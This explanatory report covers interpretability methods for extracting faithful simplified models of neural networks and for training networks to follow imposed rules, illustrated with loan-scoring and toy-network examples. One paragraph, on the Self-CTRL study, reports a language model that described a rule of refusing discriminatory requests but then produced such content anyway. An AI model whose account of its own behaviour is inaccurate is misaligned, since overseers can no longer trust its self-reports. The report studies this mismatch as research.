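# Faithful simplified models of neural networks: how they are extracted, and how networks are trained to follow them

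## Two ways to make a neural network and a simple model agree

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which a training procedure sets by repeated correction. Its builders choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and in all but the smallest networks they cannot work out those rules by reading the numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Interpretability research studies what networks have learned and why they behave as they do.

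In this report, extraction means building a much simpler model, such as a short rule or a small program, to fit a network that stays unchanged. The simple model should give the same answers as the network and, if possible, give them for the same reasons. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1990s were already turning recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, into finite-state automata, which are machines with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Imposition starts from the simple model and trains or constrains the network until it matches. Both tasks compare the network with the simple model, often using the same measure.

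### What a network computes

A neural network takes in numbers and outputs numbers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes it as a function and gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is 784 numbers, the grey levels of a 28-by-28 image, and its output is ten numbers, a confidence for each digit. Similarly, a network used for loan decisions takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The bank approves everyone who scores above a threshold.

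The layers lie in between, each a row of small units. A unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose one unit gives income a weight of 2, debt a weight of −1 and a recent missed payment a weight of −0.5. For an applicant with a (rescaled) income of 0.6, a debt of 0.4 and one missed payment, the total is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is also the activation. If the debt doubles, the total falls to −0.1 and the activation is zero. After training, the weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations vary. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

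*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as a chain of assignments, in which the first layer's values are computed from the input, the second layer's from the first, and so on to the output. On this view, the network is already a complete causal model of its own behaviour, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each from others, but its size makes it hard to understand. Even a toy loan network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 20 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 12,100 weights, and an auditor could read them all and still not know who will get a loan. Hesse and colleagues therefore treat explanation as the search for a simplified approximation of that causal structure, with the degree of simplification depending on the user and the task.

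Most current language models are transformers, which need a few more words. The system first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through the layers along what researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write layer ℓ as

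h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the content of the stream after layer ℓ. The attention part, Attn, moves information between positions in the text. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Attention matches the later "Aunt" to the earlier one and fetches what came next, which makes "Sally" a likely continuation. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of ordinary units like the one above. At the end the network converts the final vector into output scores, or logits, one for every token it could produce next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

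Layers only add to the stream, so its final content is the starting vectors plus everything the attention and MLP parts added. A researcher can therefore ask how much each part contributed to an answer, but the contributions are not independent, because later parts compute theirs from what earlier parts added.

A claim that a simple model "behaves like" a network applies to some range of inputs, since nobody can try them all. Barez and colleagues define the behavioural study of a network as the study of its input–output pairs on a finite test set. Researchers often define a language model's capability in the same way, as a collection of prompts that exercise it. For the bank, the test set might be last year's applications. A rule that matches the network on those applications can still disagree with it on applicants from a town where the bank has just opened a branch.

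A simplified model can also give the same answers as a network but reach them in a different way. Li and colleagues point out that a program could correctly predict every next board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be odd to say this program has a model of the game. To show that a simplified model reflects how the network actually works, researchers need causal tests, in which they change something inside the network and check whether the simplified model predicts the result.

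### One disagreement, two culprits

Suppose a bank's network decides 1,000 loan applications and approves 500 of them. An analyst proposes a simple rule that approves applicants who earn at least three times the monthly repayments and have made every payment on time for the past year, and refuses everyone else. The rule gives the same answer as the network on 940 applications, so its output agreement, which many papers call "fidelity", is 94%. A rule that approved everybody would match the network on only 500, so the two conditions capture a good deal of the network's behavior.

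The network and the rule disagree on the other 60 loans. Suppose the network refuses 40 applicants whom the rule would approve, and approves 20 whom the rule would refuse. We can't tell from the 94% figure which one is wrong, because it would be the same if the network and the rule swapped decisions.

Extraction aims to explain the network as it is, so each disputed loan counts as an error in the rule. The analyst reads the 60 files and notices that the 40 refused applicants all became self-employed within the last two years. Adding a third question, about recent self-employment, raises agreement to 980, provided that it changes no other answer. The analyst could add more questions for the last 20, but each one makes the rule longer, and a rule with enough exceptions is as hard to read as the network. One way to measure this trade-off is to count the bits needed to write down the rule together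 with the cases it gets wrong. Extraction doesn't change the network, so every applicant receives the same decision as before.

In imposition, the two-question rule is the bank's policy, so the network is wrong on the same 60 files. The bank might retrain the network with the rule's answers as the correct ones, add a penalty to the training objective for each departure from the rule, or rebuild the network so that it always follows the rule. After retraining, the bank has to check fresh applications, because a network can memorise the 60 corrections and still make the same kind of mistake elsewhere. This time the bank's decisions change, with 40 people getting loans they would have been refused and 20 others being refused loans they would have got.

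The imposed model usually fixes only part of the network's behaviour and leaves the rest to learning. If a two-question rule settled every case, the bank would have little reason to keep the network. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, studies a partial requirement from regulated lending: an increase in any exposure, such as a balance or the depth of a delinquency, must never lower the applicant's risk score. The network is free to learn how much the score should rise. Tan calls the requirement "normative rather than statistical". A model that breaks it is inadmissible however well it predicts defaults, and the requirement must hold for every possible input, not just on average over a test set.

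The same division exists in older engineering. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2015) observes that scientists use a model to understand and predict a system, so the model has to match the system. Engineers often write the model first, as a specification, and then have to build a system that matches it. In Lee's example, the model is a computer program, and a chip that does something the program does not specify is faulty. Lee adds that the match is only ever approximate in both cases.

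The data don't determine whether to hold the network or the simple model fixed, so people have to choose. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) study a case where either choice is reasonable. They prompted a language model to describe how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, and it produced a rule under which it would refuse them. But when a user asked for an argument that non-western thinkers should be ignored, the model supplied one. Their method can train the model to describe its behavior more accurately, train it to follow its description, or combine the two.

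Neither direction measures whether the borrowers repay, so a simple model can agree closely with a network and still predict real outcomes poorly, or the reverse. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a linear surrogate, a simplified model fitted only to a network's inputs and outputs, that scored about 0.92 for closeness to a network predicting medical insurance costs but underperformed on the actual costs. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar's *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reports the opposite case, though the original model there is an equation and not a network. It reduces a loan-default equation over 42 features to a readable rule over seven. Across four financial datasets, agreement with the original could fall faster than predictive performance, so some of the simple rules classified decently even though they matched the original poorly.

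### Why people want them

The simplest use of an extracted model is prediction. A loan officer can work through two questions while the customer is at the desk, but not a calculation with 12,100 weights.

Auditors also need a readable model. The US Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS reported in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A good simplified model lets an auditor see whether a rent record affects the decision. If the auditor has only a 94% rule that leaves out rent, they may wrongly conclude that rent has no effect, when it drives the decision on some of the 60 disputed loans. A lender could even choose the rule because it hides those loans, a practice known as fairwashing.

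European law now gives people refused by an automated decision a right to an explanation. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an operator had refused a customer an Austrian mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must receive an understandable description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and that handing over the algorithm does not suffice. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could help. The explanation must be simple enough to follow and also true of the system that made the decision, and these requirements are in tension. A surrogate that only tends to reach the same decision as that system would seem to meet only the first requirement.

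Repairing a network tends to involve both tasks. Researchers extract an account of the network, find a dependence that should not be there, and then retrain the network to remove it. Hesse and colleagues found that image classifiers can rely on the absence of a feature, for example by counting the lack of another breed's snout as evidence for an Irish setter. Standard explanation methods tend to miss this, and taking it into account removed biases from the networks more effectively.

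Imposing a simple model on a network has most to offer for assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will keep to some limit. Tests on a finite set of inputs can confirm that a network has a capability, but Barez and colleagues note that such tests cannot verify that a capability is absent. Tan's constraint removes the need for such tests for one narrow property, because the architecture makes a violation mathematically impossible. Nobody has a comparable construction for broad properties of large models, so researchers study the models' internal workings instead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour among the field's goals.

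### Smaller is not the same as simpler

Engineers also shrink networks just to save computing time or memory, using techniques that can be confused with those for making faithful simplified models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the usual ones. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little to the output. Quantization stores numbers at lower precision. Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". These techniques succeed if they save time or memory without losing too much accuracy. Storing each of the toy loan network's 12,100 weights in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the memory they take to a quarter, but makes them no easier to understand. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) says it is unclear whether a distilled student keeps the features that made its teacher's decisions interpretable, because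 most work on distillation looks mainly at accuracy.

The boundary depends more on purpose than on technique. Distillation becomes a form of extraction if the student is a decision tree that a person can read, and researchers may delete a network's connections just to make it readable.

### Ablation, intervention and KL divergence

An intervention sets a value by hand and then runs the rest of the computation with it. For example, we can raise one applicant's income from €2,000 to €3,000 a month, keep the other inputs the same, and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. We can also set an activation inside the network, for instance to the value it has in a run on a different applicant.

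Ablation disables part of a network, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its average. For example, a researcher can set the unit that responds to missed payments to zero for all 1,000 applications and count how many decisions change. Many changes would show that the network needed that unit, but seeing none would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because another part of the network may have compensated.

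Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For probabilities P from the network and Q from the simplified model, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outputs x. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they separate. Suppose that the network gives an application a 90% probability of approval and a simplified model gives it 60%. Both would approve, so output agreement registers no difference, but the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Order matters: with P and Q swapped the result is about 0.31. And if the simplified model gives zero probability to an output that the network considers possible, the divergence is infinite, which is why a rule that answers only yes or no needs softening into probabilities before anyone can score it this way.

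## What makes a simplified model faithful

A simplified model can be held to three standards. The weakest is that it gives the same outputs as the network on a sample of inputs, as the two-question rule in the bank example did for 940 of 1,000 past applications. A stronger standard requires the same outputs on new kinds of input too, such as applications from a town where the bank has just opened a branch. The strongest concerns what happens inside the network. If the rule has a step that checks for missed payments, something in the network should do the same job, and changing that part of the network's processing should affect its decision just as changing the step affects the rule's answer.

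Popular explanation methods often aim only to match a network's outputs. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on inputs close to one chosen case, and measures success by the average distance between the two sets of outputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, however different they are inside. The explanation therefore carries no information about how the network gets from input to output. LIME's supporters count ignoring the network's internals as an advantage, since it lets the method work on any system.

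A network can even match a simple model on every possible input and still work differently. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a tiny example. Their network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output "true" only when both are true. It has two inner units:

first unit = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

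second unit = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The output is "true" if the units add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.05 when both inputs are true, to 0.5 or 0.55 when only one is, and to 0 when neither is. The network is therefore correct on all four possible inputs.

The obvious simple model has one variable for whether the first input is true and another for whether the second is. If the two units represented these variables, we could take the first unit's value from a run on (true, false) and the second unit's value from a run on (false, true), and get "true". Instead, the network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". The sum exceeds 1 only with the two contributions of 0.05, so each unit also carries a little information about the other input, which the simple model leaves out.

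There are 32 swaps of this kind, 16 for each unit, and 26 of them give the output that the simple model predicts. That is 81.25%, which sounds better than it is. If the network did its work elsewhere and these units had no effect at all, the score would still be 75%, because most swaps should leave the answer unchanged. On the eight swaps that should change it, the network gets only four right. (A single training step aimed at the swaps repaired this network.)

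### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction is a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. To apply it to a network, researchers match each variable of the causal model to a group of units and ignore the units left over. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to its units. Let τ translate states of the network N into states of the causal model C, and let ω translate interventions on N into interventions on C. The condition is then

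τ(N after intervention i) = C after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation. It should make no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the causal model.

Many interventions on a network have no equivalent in the causal model. Setting a unit to 37.2, for example, may not correspond to anything, especially if the unit never takes that value. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying values from a real run. The network processes a base input, but some of its inner values come from a run on a second input, the source. Running the causal model on the source input too determines what those values should mean. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that such interventions may be the more natural ones to consider for neural networks.

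Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes a + b and then adds c. The causal model C therefore has an inner variable S = a + b, and the researcher guesses that some location L in the network holds the same sum. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
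2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on the base input again, but with the recorded activations at L.
4. Do the same in the causal model. With S set to 9 and c still 3, the output is 12, so the network should output 12 as well.

Write C(b; S ← s) for the causal model's output on base input b when S has the value it takes on source input s, and N(b; L ← s) for the network's output after the matching swap. The hypothesis requires

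C(b; S ← s) = N(b; L ← s) for every base input b and source input s.

A second set of swaps tests the location that should hold c. Taking c from the same source should give 3 + 6 = 9. If the equation holds for both variables and all pairs of inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

One correct answer proves little. If L held b + c instead, the swap in the example would give 1 + 11, which is also 12, and if it held a + c, the result would be 10 + 2, which is 12 again. The source (4, 7, 9) tells the three apart, because they now predict 14, 17 and 15. Researchers therefore run many pairs and report the interchange accuracy, the share that come out right. Over n inputs it is

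(1/n²) × the number of pairs (b, s) for which C(b; S ← s) = N(b; L ← s).

Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs. In larger problems researchers have to sample.

When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the test reduces to comparing outputs. Perfect interchange accuracy on a set of inputs therefore guarantees that the causal model's outputs match the network's on that set. It guarantees nothing about other inputs, so a causal model can pass every swap on past loan applications and still fail on applications from a new branch.

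Swaps can also show that a network doesn't use some of the information it contains. Li and colleagues describe a network whose inner state has two halves. One half encodes a fact about the world, but the later layers use only the other half. A probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from the activations, would find the fact and wrongly suggest that the network uses it.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues observed something similar in BERT, an early transformer. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". It scored 88% on a hard test, against 46% for an older type of network. They hypothesized that BERT works out how matching phrases in the two sentences relate, then combines these relations step by step. To test this, they swapped activations between 1,000 examples and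 looked for the largest subset in which every swap had the effect their causal model predicted. BERT's subset was sizeable for almost all the phrases they tested, while the older network's subsets were much smaller. For one phrase, they used probes to find its relation encoded at nearly every location they examined, but only a few locations affected the answer when swapped.

Researchers using the method need a hypothesis about both the causal model and where in the network to look for it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because they may miss existing structure if they test the wrong locations.

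### When the match is only partial

A simplified model rarely matches a large network on every swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate causal abstraction as the practical aim for such networks. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a simple inner representation that completely determines ChatGPT's output, though they think it possible for small networks trained on arithmetic. They see more promise in partial accounts, such as one about a single unit in a network trained on Amazon reviews. Fixing that unit at one value made the generated text negative and at another made it positive, although the unit did not determine which character came next.

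Geiger and colleagues say that measuring a partial match requires choosing how to compare two outcomes, which interventions to try and how often, and how to summarise the results. Interchange accuracy is one combination of these choices. Another might compare outcomes using KL divergence instead of recording only whether they match.

An intermediate score is hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a causal model that passes 70% of its swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small, an older language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, every informative causal model was partly right. Among the sums of two numbers, the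 sum of the first and second fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so they let different causal models cover different inputs. For one group of inputs, the network might add the first two numbers and then the third, while for another group the numbers are still separate. They assign the remaining inputs to a trivial model, whose only inner variable is the final answer. This model passes every swap but gives no insight into the calculation, so high interchange accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is informative. They therefore also report coverage, the share of inputs that an informative model explains.

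Accuracy trades off against coverage. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. At a required interchange accuracy of 100%, individual causal models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, single models covered every input, so combining them added nothing. The addition task showed the same pattern. However, the procedure assigns inputs to causal models based on how their swaps turned out, so the coverage figures show how many of the tested inputs fit but can't be used to predict which causal model a new input will follow.

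### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the output should usually change in a predicted way. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts from Redwood Research, describes a related test in which the output should stay the same. The test is based on the idea that any hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are replaceable. If L holds only a + b, then replacing its activations on (1, 2, 3) with those from any other input whose first two numbers add up to 3 should not change the output.

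To scrub the addition network on (1, 2, 3), a researcher works backwards from the output. They replace the activations at L with those from a randomly chosen input that has the same a + b, such as (0, 3, 8), and the activations at the location for c with those from a random input that has the same c, such as (7, 5, 3). Parts that play no role in the hypothesis get activations from inputs chosen entirely at random. The researcher repeats this for the parts that feed into L, and so on back to the input. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. The score is the share of the network's original performance that remains across many such runs.

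This tests whether the parts outside the hypothesis really don't matter, which a single interchange intervention does not. But as Geiger and colleagues point out, the causal model serves only to choose the replacement inputs. Nobody intervenes on the causal model itself, so scrubbing never tests whether putting a 9 in place of a 3 yields 12. Scrubbing also has its own version of the trivial model. Under a hypothesis where every part matters and no two inputs count as alike, the only permitted replacement for an input is the input itself, so the network passes automatically.

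Redwood Research used the method on a small language model that continues repeated patterns, like the "Aunt Sally" example, and on a network that checks whether brackets balance.

### Can a swap succeed for the wrong reason?

So far L has been a fixed group of units, but networks often spread a quantity over many units that also do other jobs. No single unit holds a + b, but a weighted combination of them may. Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations, and several directions together span a subspace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the directions whose swaps best match the causal model. For a direction v of length 1, the swap turns the base activations u into

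u + ((u′ − u) · v) v,

where u′ are the source activations. Only the component along v changes. With this method, researchers found that a small network for comparing pairs of objects carried out a simple step-by-step procedure exactly, although no individual units corresponded to the steps.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a swap can produce the right output through a "dormant parallel pathway" that the network doesn't normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion. Their toy example is a network that copies a number x. Its first and third units both hold x, and its second unit is always zero. The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, so in ordinary runs only the third unit matters. Now take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, and compare two swaps:

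| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the third unit | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap along an equal mix of the first and second units | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps give 5, as if the network had received the source input. But the second swap doesn't change the unit that normally carries the number. It takes the difference between the runs from the first unit, which has no influence on the output, and uses it to activate the second unit, which is otherwise inactive. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an interchange accuracy of 100%.

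Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop the method, defend it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They focus on the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect an illusion. The test splits a direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that can affect the output, then repeats the swap with the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. When Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third unit, which does carry the number, the output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies that unit as illusory.

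The same calculation gives 2.6 for the mixed direction, so by this test the dormant route looks more genuine than the real one. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code also rescales the remaining part to length 1, which they say would make the apparent illusion larger. In this network, rescaling instead removes the illusion, but both directions then give 5, so the test still fails to pick out the dormant route.

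Another check distinguishes the third unit from the mixed direction. If we hold the second unit at zero, which is its value in every ordinary run, swapping the third unit still gives 5, but swapping along the mixed direction gives 1.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". In their view, the activations that real inputs produce generally vary in ways that later layers partly ignore, and a good method should discover this fact about the network. They add that the toy network has more than one correct causal description. This is a fair criticism of the test, but much of the original worry remains, because a successful swap along the mixed direction could show how the network responds to an unusual state without showing how it computes its ordinary answers. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace swaps, but ask what further evidence would show that a subspace is faithful.

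The evidence from real language models is weaker than that from the toy example. One experiment used sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and stop where the other belongs. If Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes which name came first. In the MLP layers, where they reported illusions, interchange accuracy was at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 got 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a swap narrows the gap between the two names' scores. That gap can shrink by half without changing any answers. In the residual stream, Wu and colleagues found a direction with an accuracy of about 70%.

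In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, researchers fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair may represent only "give the source's answer". They recommend testing each direction on other pairs.

### Is matching the outputs enough?

The argument against relying on output agreement starts from the fact that people use simplified models to draw conclusions about untested cases, such as next year's applicants or the same network after engineers have changed part of it. Li and colleagues write that the crucial question is often whether a system's good performance has any chance of carrying over beyond the current test data.

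Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on any finite test. The true-or-false network shows that this can happen even when the test covers every possible input. Mechanisms that agree on a test may also differ on untested inputs. For example, a lookup table has no answer for a game position that is missing from it, whereas a program that applies the rules of the game does. Matching outputs are therefore not enough to determine which mechanism a network has, or what it will do where the mechanisms differ, so we also need evidence from inside the network.

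The conclusion is sound within its limits, but evidence from inside a network also comes from a finite number of tests. Its advantage is that the network uses the same parts for many inputs. If a network computes a + b and then adds c, checking 100 pairs of digits and 10 values of c gives evidence about all 1,000 inputs. This advantage disappears if the researcher is wrong about the parts, as with the mixed direction in the copying network.

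A pragmatic objection is that many users need only predictions. On this view, if a loan officer wants to know whether the network will approve a customer, a rule that predicts this reliably is good enough, even if the network reaches its decisions in some other way. The test would then be how well people using the rule can predict the network's answers on the kinds of applications the branch receives.

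Geiger and colleagues partly agree. They hold that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation, and that safety might require a perfectly faithful account on some inputs while others matter less. Someone who only feeds inputs to the true-or-false network can treat it as the simple model and never be wrong. But an engineer who used its first unit to detect whether the first input is true, and combined that unit with parts from another run, would get wrong answers.

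## How simplicity is measured

A useful simplified model must be simple as well as faithful. Researchers measure simplicity by counting the model's parts, counting the bits needed to write it down, or measuring how much work it saves in proving something about the network. These measures sometimes give conflicting results.

### Counting parts

The easiest way to measure simplicity is to count the rules in a list, the nodes of a decision tree, or the nodes and edges (connections) of a circuit. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts said to carry out one behaviour. A count is quick to compute and gives a rough idea of how much a person has to read. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) write in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that, by common convention, smaller circuits are considered easier to interpret.

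However, a count treats complicated and simple parts alike, and it is often unclear what counts as one part, as *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out. "Has the applicant paid on time for a year?" and "Does this 50-term formula give the applicant more than 0.7?" each count as one question, though the second is more complicated. In a transformer, one researcher may treat a whole MLP layer as a node while another treats each unit as a node, so their circuit sizes are not comparable.

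It is also easy to mistake a larger circuit for the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Part 1 outputs y. Parts 2 and 3 both output x. Parts 4 and 5 both output 1 if x and y differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network's output is always y.

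Part 1 alone would therefore be enough. A common search method removes one part at a time and restores any part whose removal changes the output. It can discard part 6 but stops with the other five, because removing any one of them gives a wrong answer on some input. Parts 2 and 4 together also compute y, and neither works alone, but this circuit is twice the smallest size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. The weakest, quasi-minimality, requires that the circuit contain at least one part whose removal breaks it. The second requires that removing any single part breaks the circuit, and the third that removing any group of parts does. The strongest requires that no working circuit in the network has fewer parts.

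Finding the smallest circuit is hard in general. The 200 inner units of the toy loan network have 2²⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁶⁰, which is too many to check one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the problem are NP-hard for networks made of ordinary layers. One such version is to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's answer on just one input. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the network's size. Many of the problems remain hard for shallow networks, and several standard kinds of approximation don't make them tractable.

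These results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also show that quasi-minimal circuits are tractable. Binary search finds one in a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, or about eight checks for 200 units, but the result may still contain many superfluous parts. The circuit size reported in a paper is usually the smallest that the search found, and a smaller circuit may exist.

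### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the cases it gets wrong. The minimum description length principle is to prefer the model with the smallest total:

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of the data for someone who already has the model.

Suppose the bank's head office wants to send a branch the network's 1,000 loan decisions, and the branch already has the application files. The network approved half of the applicants, so a plain list takes one bit per decision, or 1,000 bits. Head office could instead send a rule and say where the rule is wrong. If the rule is wrong on a share p of the decisions, the corrections take an average of

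H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per decision. This quantity is the entropy of p. It is largest, at one bit, when the rule is wrong half the time, and falls to zero when the rule is always right. The two-question rule is wrong on 60 decisions, so p is 0.06 and H(p) is 0.06 × 4.06 + 0.94 × 0.089, or about 0.327. For 1,000 decisions that makes 327 bits. Suppose that the rule itself takes 40 bits to state, and that the analyst has also built two decision trees:

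| What head office sends | Bits for the model | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of decisions | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-question rule, 60 exceptions | 40 | 327 | 367 |
| Smaller tree, 10 exceptions | 200 | 81 | 281 |
| Larger tree, no exceptions | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The smaller tree wins. It takes 160 bits more than the rule but saves 246 bits of exceptions, whereas the larger tree takes another 200 bits to save only 81. (Head office also has to say how many exceptions there are. This adds about 10 bits to each of the three models and doesn't change their order.)

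The calculation ranks the candidates but doesn't find them. The extra question about recent self-employment left only 20 exceptions, which take 141 bits to specify. If the three-question rule takes 60 bits to state, its total is 201 bits, lower than any other in the table.

Which model needs the fewest bits also depends on the number of decisions, because head office sends the model once but sends an exception for each mistake. With 100 decisions and the same error rates, the two-question rule would need the fewest, at 73 bits. With 10,000 decisions, the larger tree would need the fewest, at 400 bits, compared with 1,008 for the smaller tree and 3,314 for the rule.

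Description length avoids the main problem with counting, since a 50-term formula takes far more bits than a yes-or-no question. But it adds the same number of bits for every exception, however much harm the mistake could do. In the loan example, it also compares only outputs, not mechanisms. A short description may still be unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link understanding to compression but note that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

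### Describing a network's activations

Researchers have also applied description length to the inside of a network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as French text. Training usually rewards sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. At the extreme, this reward favours a dictionary with a separate feature for every passage of text, which explains nothing even though only one feature is ever active.

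Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising description length instead. If k features are active out of a dictionary of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, the description of one token takes at most about

k × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where log₂ D is the cost of saying which feature is active. An existing autoencoder for GPT-2 had 65 active features out of 25,000, which gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376.

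With one dictionary entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens, the formula gives about 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, the result of multiplying 7 by log₂ D instead of adding them, but the autoencoder has the shortest description either way. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, which captures only 93% of the variance in the activations. The figures also leave out the dictionary. At 8 bits per number, the autoencoder's dictionary would take about 154 million bits, so the autoencoder would save space over the raw activations only after about 39,000 tokens.

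An experiment on images of handwritten digits compared autoencoders that had the same reconstruction error. Those with very few active features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset, and those with many learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

Sparsity and description length can favour different dictionaries. Suppose one feature marks French text and another marks legal text, each is active on 10% of tokens, and they occur independently. An autoencoder could replace them with three features: French only, legal only, and both. The average number of active features would fall from 0.20 to 0.19, so sparsity favours the split. But the description length, which is the sum of the features' entropies, would rise from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If French and legal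 text overlapped on 9% of tokens instead of 1%, the three features would take only 0.598 bits per token, and both measures would favour them.

### Compact proofs

A good explanation should also make it easier to establish facts about a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by trying to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some value. They consider an explanation better if it allows a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

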